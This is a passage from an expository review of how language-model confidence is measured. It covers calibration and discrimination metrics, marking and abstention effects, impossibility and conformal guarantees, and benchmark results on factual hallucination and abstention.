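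AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The example has 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 20 = 900 of them, and the two tie in 45 × 15 + 20 × 20 = 1,075. AUROC is therefore (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63. If confidence is constant, every pair ties and AUROC is 0.5.

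Only the order of the confidences affects AUROC. Lowering 0.9 to 0.75 would fix the overconfidence without changing the order, as the last column shows:

| Measure | Original (0.9 and 0.5) | Constant (0.65) | Corrected (0.75 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.226 | 0.2275 | 0.2125 |
| Log loss | 0.670 | 0.647 | 0.615 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

Real methods can also rank differently on the two kinds of measure. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a confidence based on perplexity, which averages over tokens, had a better AUROC than the probability of the whole answer (0.71 against 0.68) but a worse ECE (0.74 against 0.52).

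A user who wants fewer errors can set a threshold and accept only answers with at least that confidence. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the accepted answers against coverage, the share of answers accepted, as the threshold changes. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 gives 60 per cent coverage and a 25 per cent error rate, while accepting every answer gives a 35 per cent error rate. If every answer has the same confidence, the user can only accept all of them or none. Farquhar and colleagues plot accuracy instead of error, and summarise the curve by the area under it.

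Yona and colleagues prefer to show how many right answers are lost with each reduction in errors. At a threshold of 0.9, the user in the example loses 20 of the 65 right answers. They advise against relying on ECE, which averages over all the answers, or on AUROC alone, which doesn't show how many right answers are lost to reach a particular error rate. They also want methods compared at the same error rate, since anyone can reduce errors by raising the threshold.

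The concern about AUROC is justified. Suppose another method gives high confidence to 17 of the right answers and the same lower confidence to the other 83 answers. Its AUROC is also 0.63, but a user could accept those 17 answers without error, while no cutoff on the original confidences brings the error rate below 25 per cent.

### The choice of questions

All these results depend on which questions the model is asked. If it also answered 100 trivial questions, all correctly and with confidence 1, its AUROC would rise from 0.63 to about 0.85 and its ECE would fall from 0.09 to 0.045, even though its confidence about the original questions would be no better.

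Good calibration on a whole benchmark can also hide poor calibration on parts of it, such as individual topics. Suppose that half of the 40 answers at confidence 0.5 are about history, with 18 right, and half are about geography, with two right. Together they look perfectly calibrated, but someone who asks only about geography will find that these answers are right one time in ten. Matta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the questions a model gets wrong, on which any confidence above zero is too high. Topics are a fairer test, because any forecaster who is ever unsure would fail theirs, and users can't pick out those questions in advance.

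The proportion of unanswerable questions in a test also affects how systems compare. *MARO* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, using 90 answerable questions and ten unanswerable ones. On the answerable questions, two of the systems scored about 0.10 higher than a stricter one. Over all 100 questions, they scored slightly lower than the stricter system because it declined all ten unanswerable ones. The differences over all 100 were well within sampling error, so including the unanswerable questions removed the two systems' lead but did not show that the stricter system was better.

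### Mistakes in marking

Free-form answers rarely match the reference answer word for word, so researchers usually need software to mark large numbers of them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic marking methods using four models, four datasets and eight sources of confidence. Changing only the marking method changed which source of confidence had the best AUROC.

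They trace much of this to length. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer. One common marking method, the F1 version of ROUGE-L, measures how much of the wording an answer shares with the reference, and it tends to mark long answers as wrong. Confidence based on the answer's probability then seems to predict errors, partly because both the confidence and the marks depend on length. Using length itself as the confidence score did quite well under this kind of marking, but came last when language models did the marking.

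For the 100 answers, AUROC rises from 0.63 to 0.74 if those at confidence 0.5 are longer and the software wrongly rejects ten of the 20 right ones.

Random marking mistakes do less damage to comparisons between confidence methods because, as Santilli and colleagues explain, errors unrelated to confidence don't favour one method over another. They still distort the scores. If the software in the example reversed one mark in ten at random, AUROC would fall to about 0.60. ECE would rise from 0.09 to 0.12, because the measured accuracy of the confident answers would drop from 75 to 70 per cent.

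Santilli and colleagues also had people mark 450 answers, with four people marking each one. Language-model judges agreed best with the human marks. The researchers recommend using such judges, but only after checking them against people on the task in question. They also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the confidence method, because its mistakes could then affect both.

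Researchers can try to correct for a judge's error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same correction to two models can make the worse one look better if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Running the judge several times doesn't solve this. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that repeated grading doesn't measure all of a judge's errors, and a judge with a consistent bias will repeat it.

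### Several claims in one answer

A biography may contain dozens of true and false claims, so a single confidence score for the whole text is not very informative. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, used software to extract 150 factual claims, and checked each claim by hand. To get a confidence score for a claim, they had a model write questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. Regenerating each sentence instead would have been misleading, because two versions could differ without disagreeing about the facts, for example if one described the person's family and the other their profession.

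Claims from one biography are also unlikely to be independent. If GPT-4 has confused two people with the same name, several claims may be wrong together, so 150 claims about 21 people provide less evidence than 150 unrelated questions.

Calibrated confidence in each claim doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole answer. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which each step has a 50 per cent chance of success. Multiplying the two gives 25 per cent confidence in the whole task. But if the steps always succeed or fail together, the task succeeds half the time, and if each step succeeds only when the other fails, the task never succeeds. Two claims in a paragraph can be related in the same ways.

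### Counting refusals and hedges

Suppose the model in the example declines the 40 questions it would have answered with confidence 0.5. If researchers exclude those questions, accuracy rises to 75 per cent, but ECE also rises, from 0.09 to 0.15, because only the overconfident answers remain. If they count the refusals as wrong, accuracy falls to 45 per cent.

Published tests score refusals in different ways. Matta and colleagues exclude them. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them as wrong so that a model can't improve its accuracy by skipping difficult questions. *ConfidenceBench*, whose questions have four options, treats a refusal as an answer with 25 per cent confidence, the level of a blind guess. However, most of the refusals in that test were on questions about the wording of texts, and the models mostly gave copyright as the reason, so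 those refusals don't show that the model lacked the answer.

*I-CALM* (2026) lets the model decline to answer but then asks it for its best guess. The guesses show how many errors the refusals prevented and how many right answers they withheld. If half of the 40 guesses in the example were right, the refusals would have prevented 20 errors and withheld 20 right answers.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measure calibration only on answers given without a hedge, so that a refusal doesn't count twice. This also avoids an ambiguity, since a confidence of 90 per cent after "I don't know" could mean that the model is sure it doesn't know. They score restraint separately:

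restraint = 1 − (right + wrong) / n

avoidance of false assertions = 1 − wrong / n

Here "right" and "wrong" count only unhedged answers, and n is the number of valid replies. A model that hedged every answer would get full marks on both scores. This matters less on the benchmark, whose questions were chosen because the model probably can't know the answers, but on ordinary questions the scores would reward unnecessary hedging.

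How hedges are scored can also reverse the verdict on a system. In *MARO*, one system usually responded to unanswerable questions by saying the information was missing and then offering related facts. The system handled these questions correctly if such responses count as abstentions, but if they count as answers, it seems to have answered confidently without evidence. A stricter system avoided this ambiguity, but it refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run, and it had retrieved supporting evidence for about half of the questions it refused.

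## Whether calibration can be guaranteed

The proofs about truth define the correct answer to be different from whatever the model answers. The same method works against forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of rain each morning by applying a fixed rule to the weather so far, and it rains exactly when the announced chance is below one half. No rule can make this forecaster calibrated. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) credits this argument to David Oakes and A. P. Dawid, who both published on the question in 1985.

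Take a forecaster who adds one to the number of rainy days so far and divides by the number of days so far plus two. The first six days go like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Weather | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain |

A dry day follows every forecast of 50 per cent or more, and a wet day follows every lower one, so the calibration error never falls below 0.5, even though it rains on half the days and the forecasts settle close to 50 per cent. Every other fixed rule has the same problem when the weather depends on its forecasts in this way.

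(The result depends on treating 49 and 50 per cent as different forecasts. Smooth ECE, which blends nearby confidences, would fall towards zero in this example. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) shows that a fixed rule can always achieve a smoothed kind of calibration.)

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) gives an example in which the forecast changes the chance of rain. A forecast of 30 per cent leads to an 80 per cent chance of rain, a forecast of 80 per cent leads to a 20 per cent chance, and no forecast equals the chance it produces. Oakes was responding to Dawid, who had proved that a forecaster who starts with probabilities for every possible run of weather, and updates them consistently, is always certain of being calibrated. The example shows that such a forecaster can still be miscalibrated.

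Mark Schervish replied that an opponent who can make one forecaster look bad will find it harder to do the same to many at once, but Belot reports another result of Schervish's, that some sequences of weather defeat every computable forecaster with a fixed rule. No program can generate such a sequence, since that program could also forecast it perfectly. Dawid answered that any consistent computable forecaster assigns these sequences a total probability of zero. Belot proves that they are nevertheless typical in a topological sense: whatever the weather has been so far, a long enough run of unfavorable days can ruin the forecaster's record, and typical sequences contain such runs again and again.

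### A forecaster that randomises

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes. Each outcome may depend on the forecaster's method and on all past forecasts, but not on the random draw for the current forecast.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 45 and 55 per cent. Since the weather can't depend on the toss, it will rain about equally often after each forecast. If it rains about half the time, both forecasts are off by only about five percentage points. If it rains more often, the forecaster can move to a higher pair.

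Randomising a forecast can guarantee calibration only if the random draw stays hidden until the outcome is settled. It doesn't help if someone asks a chatbot how likely they are to go for a run today and then runs only if the reply is below 50 per cent, because they see the result of the draw before they decide.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker". Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including any probabilities it involves. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of a fixed set of values. These forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, so the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use.

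The forecaster doesn't actually know the strategy, and needs one reply that is good against all of them. John von Neumann's minimax theorem supplies it. In a game with finitely many strategies, where both players may randomise, if every strategy of one player has a reply that achieves a certain average result, then some single randomised strategy achieves that result against all of them. Without both of those conditions, the inference can fail. (Hart says that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".)

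The proof also gives a meaning to "long run" and "approximately". If the forecaster uses N evenly spaced values over T days, then

expected calibration error ≤ 1/(2N) + ½√(N/T)

The error is ECE with a separate bin for each forecast value. The first term comes from rounding, because no probability is more than 1/(2N) from the nearest permitted value. The second comes from chance, because the share of rainy days in each bin will differ from the true probability. After N³ days the two terms are equal and add to 1/N. So ten forecast values and 1,000 days guarantee an expected error of at most 0.1, and lowering that bound to 0.01 takes 100 values and a million days. The expected error is an average over the random draws, so the error in a single run can be larger.

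Hart's proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists, but other papers give explicit procedures.

### Calibration without knowledge

This forecaster is guaranteed to be calibrated without using any knowledge of meteorology, so good calibration is no evidence that a forecaster has such knowledge. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), rain falls every other day, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent is as well calibrated as a forecast that is right every day. Schervish, quoted in the statistics forum thread *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, doubted that calibration had any role in learning from experience.

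The constant forecast would fail a stricter test that checked odd and even days separately. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes how a randomising forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a program could carry out. Such a forecaster has to detect simple patterns like rain every other day, but it still needs no prior knowledge of the weather. The guarantee may take effect only in the distant future.

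Alvaro Sandroni proved a general limit on testing forecasters. If a test always finishes after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can also pass nearly always by randomising. But passing may take an enormous amount of computation. For one quick test, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which no known algorithm for ordinary computers does efficiently. Comparing two forecasters by a proper score, such as the Brier score, avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require deciding whether either one knows the true probabilities.

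### Recalibration on held-out questions

The randomising forecaster needs the outcome of each forecast before making later ones, but a chatbot rarely gets feedback on whether its last answer was right. Developers can instead recalibrate the model by marking its answers to questions it was not trained on and using the results to correct its confidence on new questions.

The simplest correction replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy, as when 0.9 became 0.75 in the 100-answer example. Others fit a curve. A correction that keeps the answers in the same order leaves discrimination unchanged, as it did in that example.

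Recalibration comes with a guarantee if the new questions are random draws from the same source as the marked ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 marked answers at one confidence level are enough to estimate the accuracy at that level to within five percentage points, with at least 95 per cent probability. This holds for any model. For the 60 answers in the example, the guaranteed margin is about 18 points, so the corrected figure of 0.75 is rough.

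### Removing claims until the answer is probably true

Recalibration changes the confidence attached to an answer, whereas conformal methods fix the confidence in advance and change the answer to fit it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a version for free-form text. A less specific answer is more likely to be correct, so the method deletes the least certain claims from an answer until the remaining claims are all true with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

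It needs n calibration questions and works as follows:

1. A language model answers each calibration question, and software splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Every claim gets a score. The best scoring method in their tests counts how many of five other sampled answers support the claim.
3. People check the claims. For each question, the method records the score of the highest-scoring false claim, since deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims.
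4. It sorts these n recorded scores from low to high and takes number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores no higher than the threshold and has a language model join the rest into a paragraph.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions, α is 0.2, and the recorded scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. A new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which claim it is. If the new question resembles the other nine, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. It therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being among the lowest eight. In that case, it is no higher than the threshold, and the method deletes every false claim.

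The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the scores, but with random scores the method would have to delete more true claims to achieve it. If deleting claims can only make an answer safer, the chance that all the remaining claims are true is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so an 80 per cent confidence attached to every filtered answer is nearly calibrated when n is large. Very high targets need more data. For example, a 99 per cent guarantee takes at least 99 calibration questions.

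Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25 to about 80 per cent, and the method kept around half of the claims. From a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, it deleted a birth date and a claim about award nominations but kept the information about his career at *The Globe and Mail*. It deleted every claim from the biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the final answer only expressed uncertainty and suggested using a search engine.

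An empty answer counts as true under this guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested similar filters on models that received reference texts, and found that high targets often left little or nothing useful. They recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim. They also found that small models that check whether a reference text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as language models asked for their confidence, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

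### When new questions differ from old ones

The conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A developer who calibrates on last year's questions can lose the guarantee if users start asking about something else. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the guarantee fails when the calibration data differ from the conditions of use.

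The model also has to stay the same between calibration and deployment. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested conformal methods that return a set of candidate answers, with a target of 70 per cent of sets containing the right one. For a small Qwen model, 70.8 per cent of sets did so when calibration used the same settings as deployment, and 60.1 per cent did under the worst mismatch. Two larger Qwen models stayed within a percentage point of the target even in their worst cases.

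Even without any change, the guarantee is an average over all questions, so it can hide poor results on particular topics, as good calibration on a whole benchmark can. Calibrating separately by topic fixes this for topics chosen in advance, but each topic needs its own marked examples. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a poor threshold. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into halves for calibration and testing, the share of fully true answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

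An error rate averaged over all questions can also be low when many of the answers a system gives are wrong. Suppose a system answers 20 of 100 questions, abstains on the rest, and gets ten answers wrong. It answers only 10 per cent of the questions wrongly, but half of its answers are wrong. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 control the error rate among the answers given, which is closer to what a user wants, but they can still meet their target by abstaining on nearly every question.

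*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks when a system can promise both a limit on its error rate and a minimum share of questions answered. The mix of questions may change, but the chance of error on any given question must not. Marked old questions help to estimate the error rate, and unmarked new ones the share of questions the system will answer. If developers know only a limit on how much more common any kind of question has become, no method can certify both promises for every such change, however much data they have. Certification becomes possible if they have a correct list, fixed in advance, of the groups of questions whose frequencies may change.

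In 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued no false certificates. It certified 583 settings when given the exact changes in frequency, but only eight when it had to estimate them. On a real change, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, it certified nothing, which is sound but of no use to a developer.

### Truth and calibration compared

The impossibility proofs for truth and for calibration are closely related. Both allow the system to see correct answers as it goes along, and both choose the next correct answer to suit its reply. The main difference appears when the system can randomise:

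| System | Right about every question | Calibrated in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one program with a fixed rule | Some computable truth makes it wrong infinitely often | Some computable sequence keeps its calibration error at 0.5 or more |
| All such programs together | A single uncomputable truth makes each of them wrong infinitely often | A single uncomputable sequence leaves each of them uncalibrated |
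| Programs that randomise | Still impossible for undecidable questions | Possible to any chosen accuracy, if the outcome can't depend on the current random draw |

A randomised program can't solve the halting problem, even if it only has to be right with probability above one half on each question. If one could, a deterministic program could go through the possible random draws until one answer had more than half the probability, and it would then solve the halting problem itself, which is impossible. Calibration is a much weaker requirement, and a randomised forecaster could be calibrated about which programs halt without solving the halting problem, if it were told the correct answer after each forecast.

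Calibration can hold for ever narrower kinds of question, but that guarantee can't extend to each question separately. A halting question has a fixed answer, so the only perfectly calibrated confidence in "yes" for that question alone is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration on every single question would therefore require getting every answer right. A program that did this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

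## Whether models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones

Guarantees such as the conformal one hold for any model, good or bad, so they don't show how well a real model's confidence predicts its errors. The early evidence was encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's 2023 chart, described earlier, also showed good calibration for GPT-4 before reinforcement learning.

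On questions like these, a single token holds the whole answer, so its probability can serve as the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) put each question to a model 50 times at temperature 1 and grouped the replies by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is correct. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

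They ran more than 650 of these tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models that answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Among these base models, calibration had no relation to accuracy.

Nobody had trained the models to do this. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that extends the earlier argument about distribution calibration to meanings. They argue that a miscalibrated model would have left an easy improvement unused. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Its average penalty for the choice between its favourite answer and the alternatives is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. If it slightly lowered the probability of every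 wording of its favourite answer, so that they totalled 0.6, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its penalty, and they assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

Such an adjustment isn't always easy, because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the eventual answer, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, and for that it needs some estimate of where the reply will end up. It doesn't need to know whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration where a model can predict its own answers before it starts writing, and not elsewhere. (They have a full proof only for the link between calibration and the penalty. The other steps rest on weaker theorems and on the experiments.)

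A model that works through a mathematics problem in writing usually can't predict its final answer at the start. Base models that reasoned this way were poorly calibrated on mathematics, although the same models were well calibrated when they answered the same kinds of problem immediately. Surprisingly, the models that reasoned in writing were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common of a model's 50 answers was almost always right, but it made up well under 100 per cent of them. To test whether the difficulty of predicting the answer explained the poor calibration, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen models to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the spread was easy to predict.

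The argument also depends on the pretraining penalty, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training that rewards preferred replies. The chat versions in the tests were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained further on example replies were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. This is only one family, and the theory allows a model to stay calibrated after such training. But most people use chat versions, often with written reasoning, which fall outside the conditions in which calibration appears without special effort.

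### The discrimination conjecture

Yona and colleagues accept that researchers can extract well-calibrated confidence from language models, but they doubt how well models can discriminate, meaning separate their right answers from their wrong ones. They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. They conjecture that improving this recognition is inherently difficult, because models may not have the information needed to discriminate. If so, a developer who wants fewer errors has to give up many right answers too, a loss Yona and colleagues call the utility tax.

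As evidence, Yona and colleagues collect AUROC values from the literature, which mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task in tests by Farquhar and colleagues. On medical questions, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 in a study by Savage and colleagues. Kang and colleagues found only 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies, the task that Yona and colleagues consider closest to the obscure facts they care about.

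These figures describe particular confidence scores on particular models, some now old. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions, since adding trivial ones raises it. The figures measure what the available methods achieved, so they do not establish the limit of what a model's internal state would allow.

Yona and colleagues use a simulation to estimate how many right answers a model loses at these values when it withholds answers to reduce its error rate. They generate 25,000 answers, three quarters of them right, with an AUROC of 0.71 and confidences meant to resemble those of a well-calibrated model in the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues. The simulated model withholds any answer whose confidence is below a cutoff. Cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent discards 52 per cent of the right answers. They put the loss at about 28 per cent for an AUROC of 0.85, and say that it becomes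 negligible only at 0.95 or more, far above what any current method achieves on questions that demand a lot of knowledge.

### Which answers the 5 per cent counts

The 5 per cent in the simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. A user who reads an answer cares more about the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which can be much higher.

The paper states its distributions, so anyone can work out the difference. It draws the scores of right answers from a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution, which leans towards 1, and those of wrong answers from a Beta(1, 1.3) distribution, which leans towards 0. For a cutoff t,

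share of right answers kept = 1 − t^1.8

share of wrong answers kept = (1 − t)^1.3

(The simulation also recalibrates the scores. This hardly affects the trade-off, because recalibration never reverses the order of two answers, though it can create ties.)

Wrong answers start at 25 per cent of all questions, so reducing them to 5 per cent means keeping only a fifth of the wrong answers. Solving (1 − t)^1.3 = 0.2 gives a cutoff of 0.71. The table applies the formulas to 10,000 questions.

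| Target | Cutoff | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Right answers discarded | Wrong share of given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 0% | 25% |
| Errors on 5% of all questions | 0.71 | 3,451 | 500 | 54% | 12.7% |
| Errors in 5% of given answers | 0.985 | 199 | 10 | 97% | 5% |

The exact loss in the middle row is 54 per cent, close to the 52 per cent that Yona and colleagues report from their random sample. The formulas also reproduce their AUROC of 0.71. But about 13 per cent of the answers this model still gives are wrong. To reduce that to 5 per cent, it has to discard 97 per cent of its right answers and answer only about 2 per cent of the questions.

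A model that gets a quarter of questions wrong and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones could still be wrong on only 5 per cent of all questions, by answering a random fifth of them. It would lose 80 per cent of its right answers, and a quarter of the answers it gave would still be wrong. Random abstention could never reduce the error rate among the answers given to 5 per cent.

So the simulation understates the loss that matters to users, which supports the conjecture. But the 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the shape of the distributions near the top, which AUROC doesn't determine. Suppose that 42 per cent of the right answers had higher confidence than every wrong answer, and that all the remaining answers tied. The AUROC would still be 0.71, but the model could keep that 42 per cent of its right answers without making any errors. The loss therefore depends on whether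 a model reliably answers a large group of questions correctly and gives those answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

A more ordinary assumption is that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With the same starting error rate of 25 per cent, the share of right answers lost is then:

| AUROC | To reach errors on 5% of all questions | To reach errors in 5% of given answers |
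|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 11% |

The middle column roughly matches the losses that Yona and colleagues report. The last column shows how much a model would gain from better discrimination. Raising the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 takes a model from answering almost nothing to keeping more than half of its correct answers.

### Two benchmarks of factual knowledge

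The benchmarks researchers use to track this trade-off ask short questions about obscure facts and don't let the model search. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of an OpenAI benchmark that contained wrong answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions the model answers correctly and the percentage of attempted questions it answers correctly. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6.

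In Yona and colleagues' plot of the results from that paper, most of the leading models declined few questions and made many errors. Models that made fewer errors did so by declining many questions, so they also gave fewer right answers. No model gave many right answers and few wrong ones.

Progress since then fits their view that models improve mainly by learning more. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on the benchmark rose from 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. If the older model's F1 and accuracy come from comparable runs, it attempted about 96 per cent of the questions and got some 43 per cent of its attempts wrong. Accuracy alone can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was any better at declining to answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, no longer measures this. Since August 2026, it has instructed models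 in its prompt not to abstain, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page.

A second benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), penalises errors directly. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change it. A guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Under F1, a guess helps whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model scoring 55.6 gains from a guess that has a 30 per cent chance of being right.

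When the company Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, leading models scored only slightly above zero, as Artificial Analysis (2025) reported. Gemini 3 Pro Preview soon reached 13. It answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly, but its "hallucination rate" was 88 per cent. That rate uses yet another denominator. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including refusals and partly right answers, so it shows how often a model bluffs when it doesn't produce the right answer. (*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item with these figures, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. That can't be correct, because 54 and 88 add up to more than 100.)

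In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which drops questions that had become too easy. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 3,000 questions remain. The table converts the published rates into shares of all questions and shares of given answers, and the second excludes partly right answers. The version 1 figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The version 1.1 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, for Claude Fable 5.2, from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A tilde marks a figure derived from the net score.

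| Model | Version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | 88% | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 15% | 8% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | ~65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
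| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | ~57% | 12% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and fits the pattern that Yona and colleagues describe. It makes fewer errors than Opus 5.5 because it encodes more facts, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

The two Gemini 4 models don't fit the pattern. When Carbon came out, it had the highest net score, 54, and the second-lowest hallucination rate of any model. It got about the same share of all questions wrong as the simulated model did at its cutoff of 0.71, but it answered 58 per cent correctly, compared with about 35 per cent in the simulation. Argon is wrong even less often. A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list. But a model that gets about half of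 these questions right is clearly not declining nearly all of them.

Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15 to 4 per cent between the two versions of the benchmark within a month, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. The change of questions may account for part of Argon's fall. Hallucination rates also depend on how much a model reasons. Carbon's rate of 11 per cent is for its high reasoning setting, and Artificial Analysis lists 4 per cent for the medium setting. This agrees with several studies that Yona and colleagues cite, in which longer reasoning made models hallucinate more and abstain less.

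Whether these results refute the conjecture depends on how many right answers the models withheld. Suppose Argon had to guess on the half of the questions it declined to answer, and its original choice to answer or decline is treated as a confidence score with two levels. If one in ten of those guesses were right, the AUROC would be 0.93, well above the values in the literature. It would be 0.85 if three in ten were right and 0.79 if half were. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 13 percentage points more of the version 1 questions than Argon did, which could mean that Astra knew more or that Argon withheld answers it knew. Running the same model with and without an instruction not to abstain, like the one Epoch AI now uses, would help distinguish these explanations.

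The Omniscience benchmark also doesn't measure calibration, because it records whether a model answers but not how confident the model is. An answer the model is 95 per cent sure of counts the same as one it is 60 per cent sure of.

### Whether the truth is there to be found

Some researchers think that low AUROC values reflect poor methods, not missing information. They think a model's activations encode whether a statement is true, and that better probes could detect this. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark) describes a linear structure in how models represent true and false statements, so a flat boundary in the space of activations can separate the two. A simple probe is trained to find such a boundary. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) and *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) argue that models hold factual information that their answers don't reveal.

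Yona and colleagues reply that probes for truth generalise poorly. They cite Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), along with papers by Marks and Tegmark and by Orgad and colleagues that are also used as evidence for the other side. The findings are compatible, because a probe can separate true from false statements about one subject and fail on another.

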